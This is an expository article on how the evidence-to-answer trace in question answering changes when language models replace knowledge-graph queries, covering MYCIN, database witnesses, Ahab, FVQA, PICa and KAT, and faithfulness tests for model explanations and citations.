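# How the path from evidence to answer is lost when language models replace knowledge graphs

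## Knowledge graphs, language models and what counts as an explanation

Question answering systems take a question in ordinary language, sometimes with a picture, and return an answer. Some look up facts in a knowledge graph, which stores entities as nodes and the named relations between them as links. Others use a neural network trained on large amounts of text and images. The difference matters most when someone asks how the system reached its answer. A graph system can list the facts it used. A neural network often answers questions that no graph covers, and it sometimes gives an account of its reasoning. But the same network generates both the account and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the account describes how the network reached the answer.

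### Facts, paths and queries

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity. *Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example (cat, is-a, domesticated animal). W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, formalizes the format in *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026). The standard calls the three positions subject, predicate and object, and defines a graph as a set of such triples. A term that appears in several triples counts as one node, so a second fact about cats is automatically linked to the first. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) lists DBpedia, which takes its contents from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which volunteers build, among the most prominent public graphs.

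Triples that share a node can be linked. A path is a sequence of linked triples that leads from an entity in the question to the answer. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) gives an example that begins (Marie Curie, educated-at, Sorbonne), (Sorbonne, located-in, Paris). Together, these two triples answer the question "In which city did Marie Curie study?", which neither answers alone. A third, (Paris, capital-of, France), extends the path to the country.

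To find such a path, a system runs a query, which is a pattern of triples with gaps in it. The query (?x, is-a, domesticated animal) returns every entity that fits the gap. The Curie question needs two conditions that share a gap: (Marie Curie, educated-at, ?x) and (?x, located-in, ?y). The database fills ?x with the Sorbonne and ?y with Paris, and the filled-in pattern is the path. The gap can be at either end of a triple, so one stored fact can answer both "What is a cat?" and "Name a domesticated animal." The weakness is that when the people who maintain a graph do not have a fact, they leave out the link, and a query that needs it returns nothing.

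None of this works until the system has matched the words of the question to nodes in the graph, a step called entity linking. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with "Ireland", which may mean the country or its national team, and "the Big Apple", which nobody can connect to New York from the words alone. With images, a detector first has to label a region "giraffe", for example, and the system then has to link that label to the graph's node for giraffes, as Wang and colleagues did in Ahab, an early system for answering questions about images. Linking mistakes are hard to spot afterwards because a query that starts from the wrong node can still return a valid path.

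### What a neural network has in place of the graph

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. It works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, image regions or entities. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question "Which continent is Kenya located in?" through a small model with 36 layers. The model looks up an embedding for each token, and each layer then updates all the embeddings, mixing in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the embedding at the end of the question determines the first word of the answer. Because "Africa" doesn't appear in the input, it has to come from the weights, the numbers that were adjusted during training and then fixed.

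Parametric knowledge is what a network can recall in this way, without looking anything up. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which the internal feature for Michael Jordan becomes active and the weights leading out of it add "plays basketball" to the numbers that pass to the next layer. The operation is multiplication and addition, and it leaves no record of which fact the network used.

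Calling a language model a knowledge base, as people often do, is misleading in a way that matters for traces. A knowledge graph holds one copy of a fact, and every query goes to that copy. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models work the same way, using triples such as (France, capital-of, Paris) and several ways of asking about each. They tracked a model with 7 billion weights during training. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact the model could already retrieve in one format did not appear in another by the time a single shared store would have supplied it. They also searched trained models for the components behind each fact in each format. In one set of tests, on countries' official languages, switching off the components for one format cut performance in that format by 29% to 89%, but by at most 8% for the same fact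 in other formats. So even a perfect map of where a model stores "Paris is the capital of France" might apply to only one way of asking the question.

A language model can also store a fact without being able to recall it reliably. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall 25–33% of them without written or hidden reasoning first. The models had particular trouble with questions that ran backwards, whereas in a graph the direction of the question makes no difference to whether the fact is there.

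A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. A common kind of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into an embedding. In the design that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, a projector converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence, with the image embeddings first and the question's embeddings after them. No step in this design has to produce the label "giraffe" or select a node in a knowledge graph. Entity linking performs this step visibly, but here it happens inside the model's layers, if it happens at all.

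### Source, steps and cause

Someone who asks a system to explain an answer may want its source, its steps or its cause. The source is the record where a person can check the fact. The steps are how the system combined several facts into a conclusion. The cause is whatever in the machine produced this output rather than another.

When a system answers by running a query, the printed path provides all three, at least from the linked entity onward. The triples are the source, their order gives the steps, and deleting a triple removes the answer unless another path leads to it. In *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) were early to note that systems that query a graph can show their chain of reasoning or their supporting facts, whereas monolithic networks "provide little insight into the computations performed".

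A language model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given a few retrieved documents, one of which states that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The citation is correct, but the model may already have had the answer in its weights and attached the document afterwards because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the output would look the same with or without it. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it.

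The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A trace is any record offered as showing how a system got from evidence to answer. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer and plausible if a person finds it convincing, and it can be one without the other.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cat on a sofa and asks whether the animal is domesticated. The system replies "Yes" and explains, "The picture shows a cat, and cats are domesticated animals." But suppose the network learned from photographs in which nearly every animal on a sofa was a pet, and it based its answer on the sofa alone. The explanation is plausible, because it is true, relevant and easy to follow, but it is unfaithful, because it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. Now suppose a second system with the same habit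 prints "upholstery score 0.93, above threshold 0.50, output yes". Most users would take that for a malfunction, yet it is the faithful explanation of the two. It is also more useful to someone about to upload a picture of a fox on a sofa, because it shows that the system may wrongly call the fox domesticated.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a medical example in which a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinician's notes and reports pneumonia. One standard tool highlights regions of the lungs, and another highlights words in the notes. Together they suggest that the model used both sources, but in this example it ignored the X-ray and relied on a phrase in the notes. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a text can set out a valid route to the solution without being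 the computation the model performed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also warn against assuming that a system is interpretable because it was designed to be, a claim that they say must be tested. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the computation must leave something out and will be wrong on some inputs.

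### Changing one thing and running it again

Nobody can read a network's reasoning directly, so researchers usually test faithfulness with a perturbation test. They change one part of the evidence or the trace, run the system again, and measure whether the answer changes. In the sofa case, an experimenter would replace the cat with a fox and keep the sofa. If the printed explanation is faithful, the answer should change from "Yes" to "No". The experimenter would then put the cat back and replace the sofa with a field, and the answer should stay "Yes". A system that bases its answer on the sofa would fail both tests.

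A count of changed outputs means little without a comparison. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one passage for each sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it answered Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. To see how much of this the planted words caused, they subtracted the rate at which the model cites the same passage with nothing planted:

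effect of the plant = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | not planted)

The effect was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. In another variant, they planted words in passages the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages again 79–90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted the citations. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model, no such control and a different rule for which answers to count, so the figures are not directly comparable. A citation that moves shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but not where the model got "Heath Ledger". To test whether the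 answer depended on the article, one would have to change the actor's name in the article and see whether the answer changed to match.

A sharper test is to predict the new answer in advance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model chains of invented facts about made-up entities and had it write out each step. They then replaced the entity in one step with another, chosen so that the remaining facts led to a known alternative answer. A wrong answer alone could result from general disruption, but the predicted alternative shows that the content of the step affected the answer. When they edited the written text, the model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and changed the network's internal activity at that step by activation patching (copying activity from another run), the figure was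 76.9%. They conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, since the model may simply be rereading the altered text. That probably explains part of the gap, but some of it may come from the limits of patching, because even patching the original fact in the prompt, which they used to estimate the largest effect to expect, succeeded only 83% of the time.

If the answer stays the same after a step is edited, the result is harder to interpret. The step may not have contributed to the answer, or the network may have carried the same information by another route that the edit did not affect. This is one reason *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes every available measure of faithfulness as a proxy that rests on assumptions, and the validation of these measures as an open problem.

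### Five candidates for the trace

Researchers disagree about what should serve as the trace now that language models do so much of the answering. Some would keep the executed query. They argue that a path that computed the answer needs no further proof of its role, and they accept that the graph leaves many questions unanswered. Others would drop the trace and judge a system by how often it is right. A third group lets a language model search the graph and choose which links to follow, so that each answer comes with a path of real triples, and a fourth has the model write out its reasoning in words. A fifth group distrusts anything a model displays and instead traces the circuits of internal activity that lead to the output. Experiments like those just described can provide evidence on the factual questions of whether a displayed graph path produces the answer when a language model stands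 between the two, whether written reasoning produces the answer, and whether that reasoning draws on the picture at all. The remaining disagreement is about how much accuracy and coverage a system gives up to provide an inspectable path, how much computing the path requires, and whether the people who receive it can use it to catch a wrong answer.

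## The case for answering by query over an explicit graph

A program that answers by querying a graph can explain its answer by printing the path it computed, so it needs no second system to reconstruct its reasoning. This is the main argument for keeping the graph. It holds well for the query itself but is weaker for the earlier steps, which turn a question and perhaps a photograph into something the program can look up, and for anything the program does with the results afterwards.

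### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Some programs could explain their answers in this way before large knowledge graphs existed. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, used if-then rules supplied by medical experts. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN built a tree of goals during a consultation, such as identifying an organism. Under each goal it stored the question it had asked the doctor or the rules it had tried, noting which rules had failed and why. The doctor could type WHY or HOW, and the program would translate the relevant part of the tree into English.

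In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category. It lists three properties of the organism that it has already established and prints the rule it is applying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the higher-level goal that this one serves. Typing HOW shows the grounds for something already established. MYCIN cites a rule for one property, and for another it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

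In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The explanations were accurate, but they left out much of what a student needs. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule included neither effect, so MYCIN could not explain the restriction. The program also could not give a medical reason for considering one type of meningitis before another, because it tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. A path through a graph has a similar limitation. It can show that the graph contains (Sorbonne, located-in, Paris) and that the answer depended on this triple, but anyone who doubts the triple has to look for evidence elsewhere.

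### Witnesses

Database researchers have a precise way of identifying the stored facts that account for an answer. A witness is a smallest set of stored facts that is enough to derive an answer to a given query. "Smallest" means that the set contains nothing unnecessary:

W is a witness for answer a to query Q if Q(W) contains a, and removing any one fact from W makes a disappear.

The two triples that place Marie Curie's studies in Paris form a witness. With the triple about France added, the set would still be sufficient, but it would no longer be the smallest possible. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses "witness" for any sufficient set and calls the smallest ones "minimal". It traces the idea to *Why and Where*, by Buneman, Tan and others, which is about where data came from and how it arrived in a database.

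Their example is a database with one table of travel agencies and another of tours. A customer asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. HarborCruz has one witness, made up of its agency entry and its boat tour to Monterey. BayTours runs boat tours to both Santa Cruz and Monterey, so it has two witnesses, each made up of its agency entry and one of the tours. If someone deletes its Monterey tour, BayTours still appears in the results. The witnesses show that either tour was enough, but an experimenter who tried only that deletion might conclude that the Monterey tour had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers have no such list of witnesses when they edit a neural network's evidence and the answer stays the same.

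A fuller record, called how-provenance, also shows how the facts combine. It uses × for facts that the query needs together and + for alternatives, so the BayTours result becomes:

agency entry × (Santa Cruz tour + Monterey tour)

Cheney and colleagues point out that two queries can always return the same results but produce different formulas, because the formula depends on how the query is written. The smallest witnesses are the same for both queries, so they identify the data that an answer depends on, regardless of the order in which the machine did its work.

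An "eager" database creates these records as the query runs by carrying notes about origins along with the data, which takes extra time and storage. A "lazy" one works out the origins only when someone asks for them. This adds nothing to the original query, but it works only while the source data are still available.

Witnesses are simplest when a query depends only on facts that are present. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) describes Vadalog, a system that applies business rules to a company's knowledge graph and records how it derived each result. In the paper's example, a trader called EGTech buys 0.3 units of an asset at a price of 124, for a total of 37.2, and later sells them at 147. The rules give a return of 0.3 × 147 − 37.2 = 6.9, and a user can trace that figure back to the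 order and the two prices. But one rule accepts an order only if the market is not closed. Vadalog infers that the market was open because the database contains no closing notice for that moment, so if someone forgot to enter one, the derivation would look just as sound.

### From a photograph to a query

Baldazzi and colleagues acknowledge that systems like theirs are hard for non-specialists to query. Ahab, which Wang and colleagues built in 2015, automatically translated English questions about photographs into queries.

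Ahab first analysed the image with neural networks. Two object detectors together recognised 224 classes of object, another network chose the three likeliest types of scene, and a third chose the ten likeliest attributes from a list of 147 that included actions and sports. Ahab then wrote these findings as triples. A photograph of giraffes produced (Img, contain, Obj-1) and (Obj-1, name, ObjCat-giraffe). Another triple, (ObjCat-giraffe, same-concept, KB:Giraffe), linked the detector's label to the entry for giraffes in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, so that a single query could cover both the photograph and DBpedia.

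Next, Ahab compared the question with 23 templates, which were sentence patterns with slots in them. A question about what the animal on the right has in common with a zebra fits a template with two slots, "right animal" and "zebra". Ahab filled the first by checking the positions of the detected objects. It filled the second by matching the word to the name of a DBpedia entry, using Wikipedia's redirects to handle synonyms and misspellings. The template then supplied a query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs of this kind. In outline, the query was:

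(Giraffe, category, ?x) and (Zebra, category, ?x)

DBpedia places each entity in categories, and those categories in broader ones. Ahab followed these links for at most three steps, to avoid categories so general that almost anything would belong to them. For the giraffe and the zebra, it returned "Herbivorous animals", "Animals" and "Megafauna of Africa". The argument for queries holds in full here, at least once the system has identified the giraffe, because the categories the query found are the answer and the links leading to them are the reason for it.

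For the same photograph, Ahab answered "Yes" to "Is this image related to zoology?" and printed this reason:

Giraffe → Herbivorous animals → Animal → Zoology

It added a second chain from the attribute "zoo" to Zoology. This looks like the same kind of explanation, but an appendix to the paper shows that Ahab decided such questions with a score:

score = 50 × D + N

D is 1 if a chain of categories or a direct link between Wikipedia articles joins the two entities, and 0 otherwise. N is the number of other entities linked to both. Ahab answered "Yes" if anything it had detected in the photograph scored more than 50. A chain of categories contributes exactly 50, so an object with a chain also needs at least one shared link to pass. An object with 51 shared links and no chain would pass. The printed reason contains real links that contributed to the score, but leaves out the shared links and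 the threshold.

Questions of this type made up 381 of the 2,402 in the test that Wang and colleagues ran. The problem is easy to fix, because Ahab had the numbers and could have printed them, as it did when it compared two photographs. Asked which was more related to transportation, it chose the one on the right and listed the three highest scores for each: 145 for vehicles, 142 for road and 112 for highway on the right, against 14 for furniture, 14 for office and 7 for cat on the left. A reader learns less about the world from these numbers than from the giraffe chain, but the average of each set of three determined the choice.

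A "No" is harder to explain because a query that finds nothing leaves no path to print. To answer "Is there any tropical fruit?", Ahab checked whether any detected object was linked to that category within three steps. If the query found nothing, the picture might have shown no such fruit, a detector might have missed it, DBpedia might have lacked a link, or the category might have been more than three steps away.

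### How well Ahab did

For the test, five people wrote questions about 700 photographs by filling in the templates. Five examiners then marked the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each, and Wang and colleagues counted marks above 3 as correct. Ahab scored 69.6%, people 92.0%, and a neural baseline 36.2%. The baseline combined embeddings of the picture and the question and predicted an answer from them. Wu and colleagues found that most methods at the time were based on this approach.

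Ahab did best on the questions that relied most on the graph. On questions about an animal's place in biological classification, such as its family or order, it scored 87.0%, while the baseline scored zero. On 17 questions that asked for an animal's close relatives, it scored 88.2%, against 76.5% for people. On questions about colour, which DBpedia could not help answer, it scored 29.8%, against 93.2% for people.

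The gap between Ahab and the baseline is an unfair measure of the two approaches. The questioners filled in the same templates that Ahab used to interpret questions, so every question came in a form it was built to handle. The baseline had been trained on a different collection, and Wang and colleagues reported that none of the questions in it needed an encyclopedia, though they considered the extra training data an unfair advantage for the baseline. The result does show that looking facts up helped with questions that depended on them, but it gives little idea of how Ahab would have handled questions in people's own words.

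Ahab gave reasons for 45% of the questions, and examiners marked more than 80% of those reasons as correct. Wang and colleagues concluded that the system was using valid reasoning. The ratings show only that the reasons were plausible, since an examiner could not have learned about the score from the chain from giraffe to zoology. The published queries are better evidence, because anyone can compare them with the printed reasons.

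The other 55% of questions were visual, and Ahab gave no reasons for its answers to them. Wang and colleagues remark that a reason would have amounted to "The corresponding pixels are brown". The missing explanation also affected the other questions, because every path began with a label from a neural network, and Ahab could explain how it used the labels but not how it arrived at them. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in performance between Ahab and people on purely visual questions to detection errors.

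### Supporting facts instead of templates

A year later, much the same group tried to do without the fixed sentence patterns. For *FVQA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016) collected 5,826 questions about 2,190 images. For each question, a volunteer chose something visible in the picture, selected a stored fact about it, and wrote a question that needed both. Every question therefore came with a supporting fact that the researchers could use to check a system's explanation. The facts came from DBpedia and from two graphs of everyday knowledge, ConceptNet and WebChild.

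Suppose a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the question is "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" A neural network first assigns the question to one of 32 types of query, in this case one that looks for objects in the picture and what they are capable of. The query returns several facts, including that dogs play frisbee, that cats chase rats and that cats climb trees. The system then compares the wording of each fact with the keywords in the question:

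score = words in common / distinct words in the two together

The highest score goes to (Cat, CapableOf, ClimbingTrees). The system answers "Cat" and gives that triple as its reason.

It answered 56.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for the best neural baseline and 78.0% for people. The answer to most questions was something in the picture. When the answer had to come from the graph instead, accuracy fell to 12.4%, compared with 54.5% for people. Strict marking explains some of the errors, since "cooking" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "preparing food".

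The system selected the volunteer's supporting fact only 41.1% of the time. It must therefore have selected a different fact for at least a quarter of its correct answers. Some of those facts may have supported the answer equally well, but others may have led to the right object for a poor reason.

The system's mistakes are a better argument for showing the fact behind an answer. When asked which object in a picture people use to chill food, the system answered "Oven" and gave as its reason that an oven is a device to heat food. When asked which animal can rest standing up, it answered "People", because people can stand up for themselves. Anyone who reads these reasons will reject the answers, whereas "Oven" alone might be taken for a visual error. However, the reasons do not show that the network had chosen the wrong type of query in the first case, or that the detectors had missed the horse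 in the second.

That network chose the right type 64.9% of the time. With it, Wang and colleagues freed users from Ahab's sentence patterns, but they also replaced readable rules with a step that nobody could inspect.

### Letting a language model write the query

Language models take this exchange further. *GRASP* (2025) describes a model that explores a graph and then writes a SPARQL query for it, without any training on that graph. The exploration matters, since a model working without help never wrote an entirely correct query for the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" The model in *KGVoyager* (2026) also searches the graph first, and is instructed to run draft queries and check the results before submitting a final one. In *MARS* (2026), as in Ahab's simplest cases, the output of the query is by definition the answer. The model finishes its work before the query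 produces the answer, so the stored facts can still explain the answer exactly.

They cannot show that the query matched the question. If a model left the date out of the Ohio query, the database would return every governor it had on record, each with a valid witness. *GraphRAGProv* (2026) makes this point about its own method, in which a language model also builds the graph from documents. The system uses how-provenance to identify the statements behind each answer and links them to their source passages. A reader can then check the query, the facts and the original text, and see where the model may have misread something. The links also supply part of what Clancey found missing from MYCIN, a place to look for the grounds of a stored fact.

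The steps before the query can leave a record too. In *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*, Schiese, Perevalov and Both (2025) worked with a system whose components exchange data through a shared graph. Each component reads its input with a SPARQL query and writes its output back as triples. The researchers turned these exchanges into sentences, first with fixed templates and then with language models. Three specialists rated the template descriptions of the queries at an average of 3.67 out of 5 for both correctness and usefulness, and mostly preferred the language models' versions. Such a record can show that a component linked "Ireland" to the country and not the national team, along with its confidence score. If that component is a neural network, the record cannot show why it made that choice.

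## The case for using a language model instead, and where the path is lost

When a language model only writes the query, the graph still supplies the answer. From 2021, researchers increasingly had the language model supply the answer as well. Graphs lacked many of the facts people ask about, and systems with a fixed set of templates could not interpret many of the questions. Dropping the graph also raised accuracy on the main test of the time. But these designs lose parts of the path from evidence to answer, and where they lose them varies by design.

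### Questions that did not fit the graph

That test was OK-VQA, which Marino and colleagues released in 2019. Crowd workers wrote its 14,055 questions about photographs, and answering each question requires knowledge from outside the picture. One photograph shows people with umbrellas in a snowy car park, and the question is "What is the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen?" Another shows a man with a surfboard, and the question is which animal to watch out for in this sport. Neither question has an obvious match among Ahab's 23 templates. A graph could help with the second only if the system first worked out that the sport was surfing and the graph linked surfing to sharks.

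Researchers first tried adding more sources, as in MAVEx, which drew on Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* that the problem was retrieving facts first and reasoning over them afterwards. The two steps may represent the picture and the question differently, so retrieval can return facts that don't help the reasoning. A network then converts each fact into an embedding, which may not keep the meaning the fact had in the graph. Teaching a network to combine facts with pictures also takes many training examples.

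The point about embeddings shows that the path from evidence to answer was already broken before GPT-3. Systems such as ConceptBERT and KRISP took facts from graphs but, unlike Ahab, did not answer by running a query. Wen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *StaR-KVQA* that most systems of this kind merged the retrieved facts into a network's hidden representations. A user could see which facts had gone in, but not which of them had produced the answer. PICa, built by Yang and colleagues, beat these systems, but they were also neural networks, so the result does not show how a language model compares with a system that answers by a printed query.

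### What PICa did and how accuracy rose

PICa converts the photograph into text. One network writes a caption, and another lists tags for what it recognises. PICa then builds a prompt from a one-line instruction, up to 16 solved examples, the caption and tags, and the question. GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, continues the prompt with an answer. For the snowy car park it gave "32 degrees". GPT-3 retrieved the freezing point of water and reasoned with it in one step, with no separate lookup.

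PICa scored 48.0% on OK-VQA, against 39.4% for MAVEx, the best earlier system. MAVEx had trained on the whole OK-VQA training set, whereas Yang and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and used the training set as a source of solved examples for its prompts. For each question, they picked the most similar examples, spread them over five prompts, and kept the answer to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. With one prompt and random examples, PICa still beat MAVEx, scoring 43.3%.

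Without the caption and tags, PICa scored 30.1%. GPT-3 could therefore match the annotators' answers to many questions without any information about the picture.

*KAT* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined GPT-3's output with entries from Wikidata and did better than PICa. Later models took in the image directly and did better still. *PaLI* (2022) concludes that using outside knowledge needs no special training, only large general models and a lot of data. *PaLM-E* (2023) reports a slightly higher score for a single general model that also handles robotics tasks. Wen and colleagues later tested several commercial models without retrieval.

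| System | Source of outside knowledge | OK-VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptBERT | ConceptNet | 33.7% |
| KRISP | Wikipedia and ConceptNet | 38.9% |
| MAVEx | Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images | 39.4% |
| PICa | GPT-3 | 48.0% |
| KAT | Wikidata and GPT-3 | 54.4% |
| PaLI | its own weights | 64.5% |
| PaLM-E | its own weights | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | its own weights | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | its own weights | 80.5% |

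Methods that convert the picture to text have fallen behind. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 55.7% in *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning*, using captions, retrieved passages and a small answering model.

High scores on OK-VQA have become hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues report 91.9% for a small model they trained further, but its sample outputs sometimes list several answers. Asked to name the sea in a photograph of a ship, a version of their model answered "atlantic, pacific". An answer earns full credit if at least three annotators gave it, so on a question like this the score measures agreement with people who were probably guessing. Four of the ten answers on file were "atlantic", and the rest were split between the Red Sea, Kamchatka and the Philippines. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the ship's number, placed the photograph at an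 Iraqi port and answered "Persian Gulf", which matched none of the answers on file.

Newer tests use more specific questions, and on these the case for doing without retrieval is weaker. The model from *PaLI* had seen Wikipedia in training, but *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) reports that it scored only 13.0% on questions whose answers were in Wikipedia articles. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on VC-VQA, a set of 30,000 questions that depend on both fine visual detail and outside knowledge. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.1% unaided and 89.9% when given the evidence.

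Flaws in the tests can also make a less traceable design look better than it is. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) audited InfoSeek, a test that supplies its own knowledge base. About 22% of the official answers had no support in that knowledge base, and 47% of the questions were ambiguous. On the original test, ReflectiVA, which pools several passages, scored 37.3%, while IBA, which picks a single passage and answers from it, scored 34.5%. After the researchers repaired the questions and answers, IBA scored 42.4% and ReflectiVA 38.1%. IBA is also easier to inspect, since there is only one passage to read.

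### The giraffe question in three designs

When Ahab was asked what the animal on the right had in common with a zebra, it looked up the categories the two animals shared. PICa and KAT have not been asked that question in any published test, but their designs determine what an inspector could read each time one component passes its output to the next. The captions, entries and answers in this example are hypothetical.

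In PICa, the captioner might write "two giraffes standing near some trees", and the tagger might add "giraffe, grass, tree". An inspector can read both, along with the rest of the prompt. The caption does not mention which animal is on the right, so if the photograph also showed an antelope there, the inspector would see that GPT-3 could not have known which animal the question meant. Yang and colleagues report a real case in which GPT-3 correctly answered that some bedroom walls were white, though the caption mentioned no colour. They attribute the answer to a guess that bedroom walls are usually white.

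PICa's caption also leaves out most of the picture. PICa miscounted the giraffes in one photograph because the description it worked from was incomplete. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pictures in VC-VQA with written descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 57.1% to 14.7%, and no model scored above 15%. The inspector can read nothing between the prompt and the answer, "Both eat plants."

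KAT initially gives the reader more text to inspect. It slides a window across the photograph, computes an embedding for each region, and compares these with the embeddings of 423,520 Wikidata entries. It keeps the 40 closest, which might include giraffe, okapi and safari park. Each entry has a name and a short description but leaves out the relations that link Wikidata entities, so even the giraffe entry may not mention what giraffes eat. Separately, GPT-3 produces a tentative answer from a caption, as in PICa, along with supporting evidence.

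All of this is text until a smaller language model, T5, takes over. Its encoder reads each entry together with the question and averages the resulting embeddings into one. An engineer could still label each average with the entry it came from. But the part of T5 that writes the answer, the decoder, then blends the averages. It gives each a relevance score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

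weight of entry i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If there were only three entries, for giraffe, zebra and acacia, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder applies a further transformation to the three embeddings and adds them in those proportions. No weight is exactly zero, so the formula never excludes an entry. The decoder repeats the calculation in each layer and for each word of the answer, and mixes the results with everything it has computed so far.

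Printing the weights would not restore the path from evidence to answer. A large weight for the giraffe entry shows that the entry made up much of the blend, but the answer might have been the same without that entry.

Gui and colleagues argue that the retrieved entries make KAT's predictions easier to interpret. The entries do help in interpreting results across the whole test. On questions about plants and animals, a version with only Wikidata scored 42.2%, one with only GPT-3's output scored 51.5%, and the full system scored 54.7%, which suggests that GPT-3 contributed more on such questions. But an inspector still cannot tell which source produced "Both eat plants."

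Researchers still build systems that merge text in this way. In *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticise systems like PICa as costly and "hard to inspect". In their own design, a language model lists what to look for in the picture and what outside knowledge the question needs. The system encodes these lists and averages them into 512 numbers, which it combines with the picture's embedding just before answering. This raised accuracy on a subset of OK-VQA from 29.4% to 39.4%. The lists are readable, but nobody can see how much of their content survives the averaging. They may also lack the fact needed to answer the question. For a photograph of people drinking wine and a question about the minimum age in Canada, the knowledge list included "legal drinking age in Canada" but not the age itself.

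The third design passes image embeddings straight into a language model. An early example was Frozen, which Yang and colleagues describe as a visual encoder trained to produce embeddings that an unmodified language model could use. It scored only 12.6% on OK-VQA, but much stronger vision-language models now work in a similar way. An inspector can read the question and the answer and look at the photograph, but has no caption or list of entries to check. The network may have recognised a giraffe, or only a large grazing animal, or it may have relied on the word "zebra" in the question, and the answer "Both eat plants" would fit all three.

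### What goes missing, in order

The first thing lost is the query, which showed how Ahab had interpreted the question. PICa's prompt contains the question but no interpretation of it. GPT-3 might take "in common" to refer to diet, habitat or appearance, and the inspector has to infer which from the answer.

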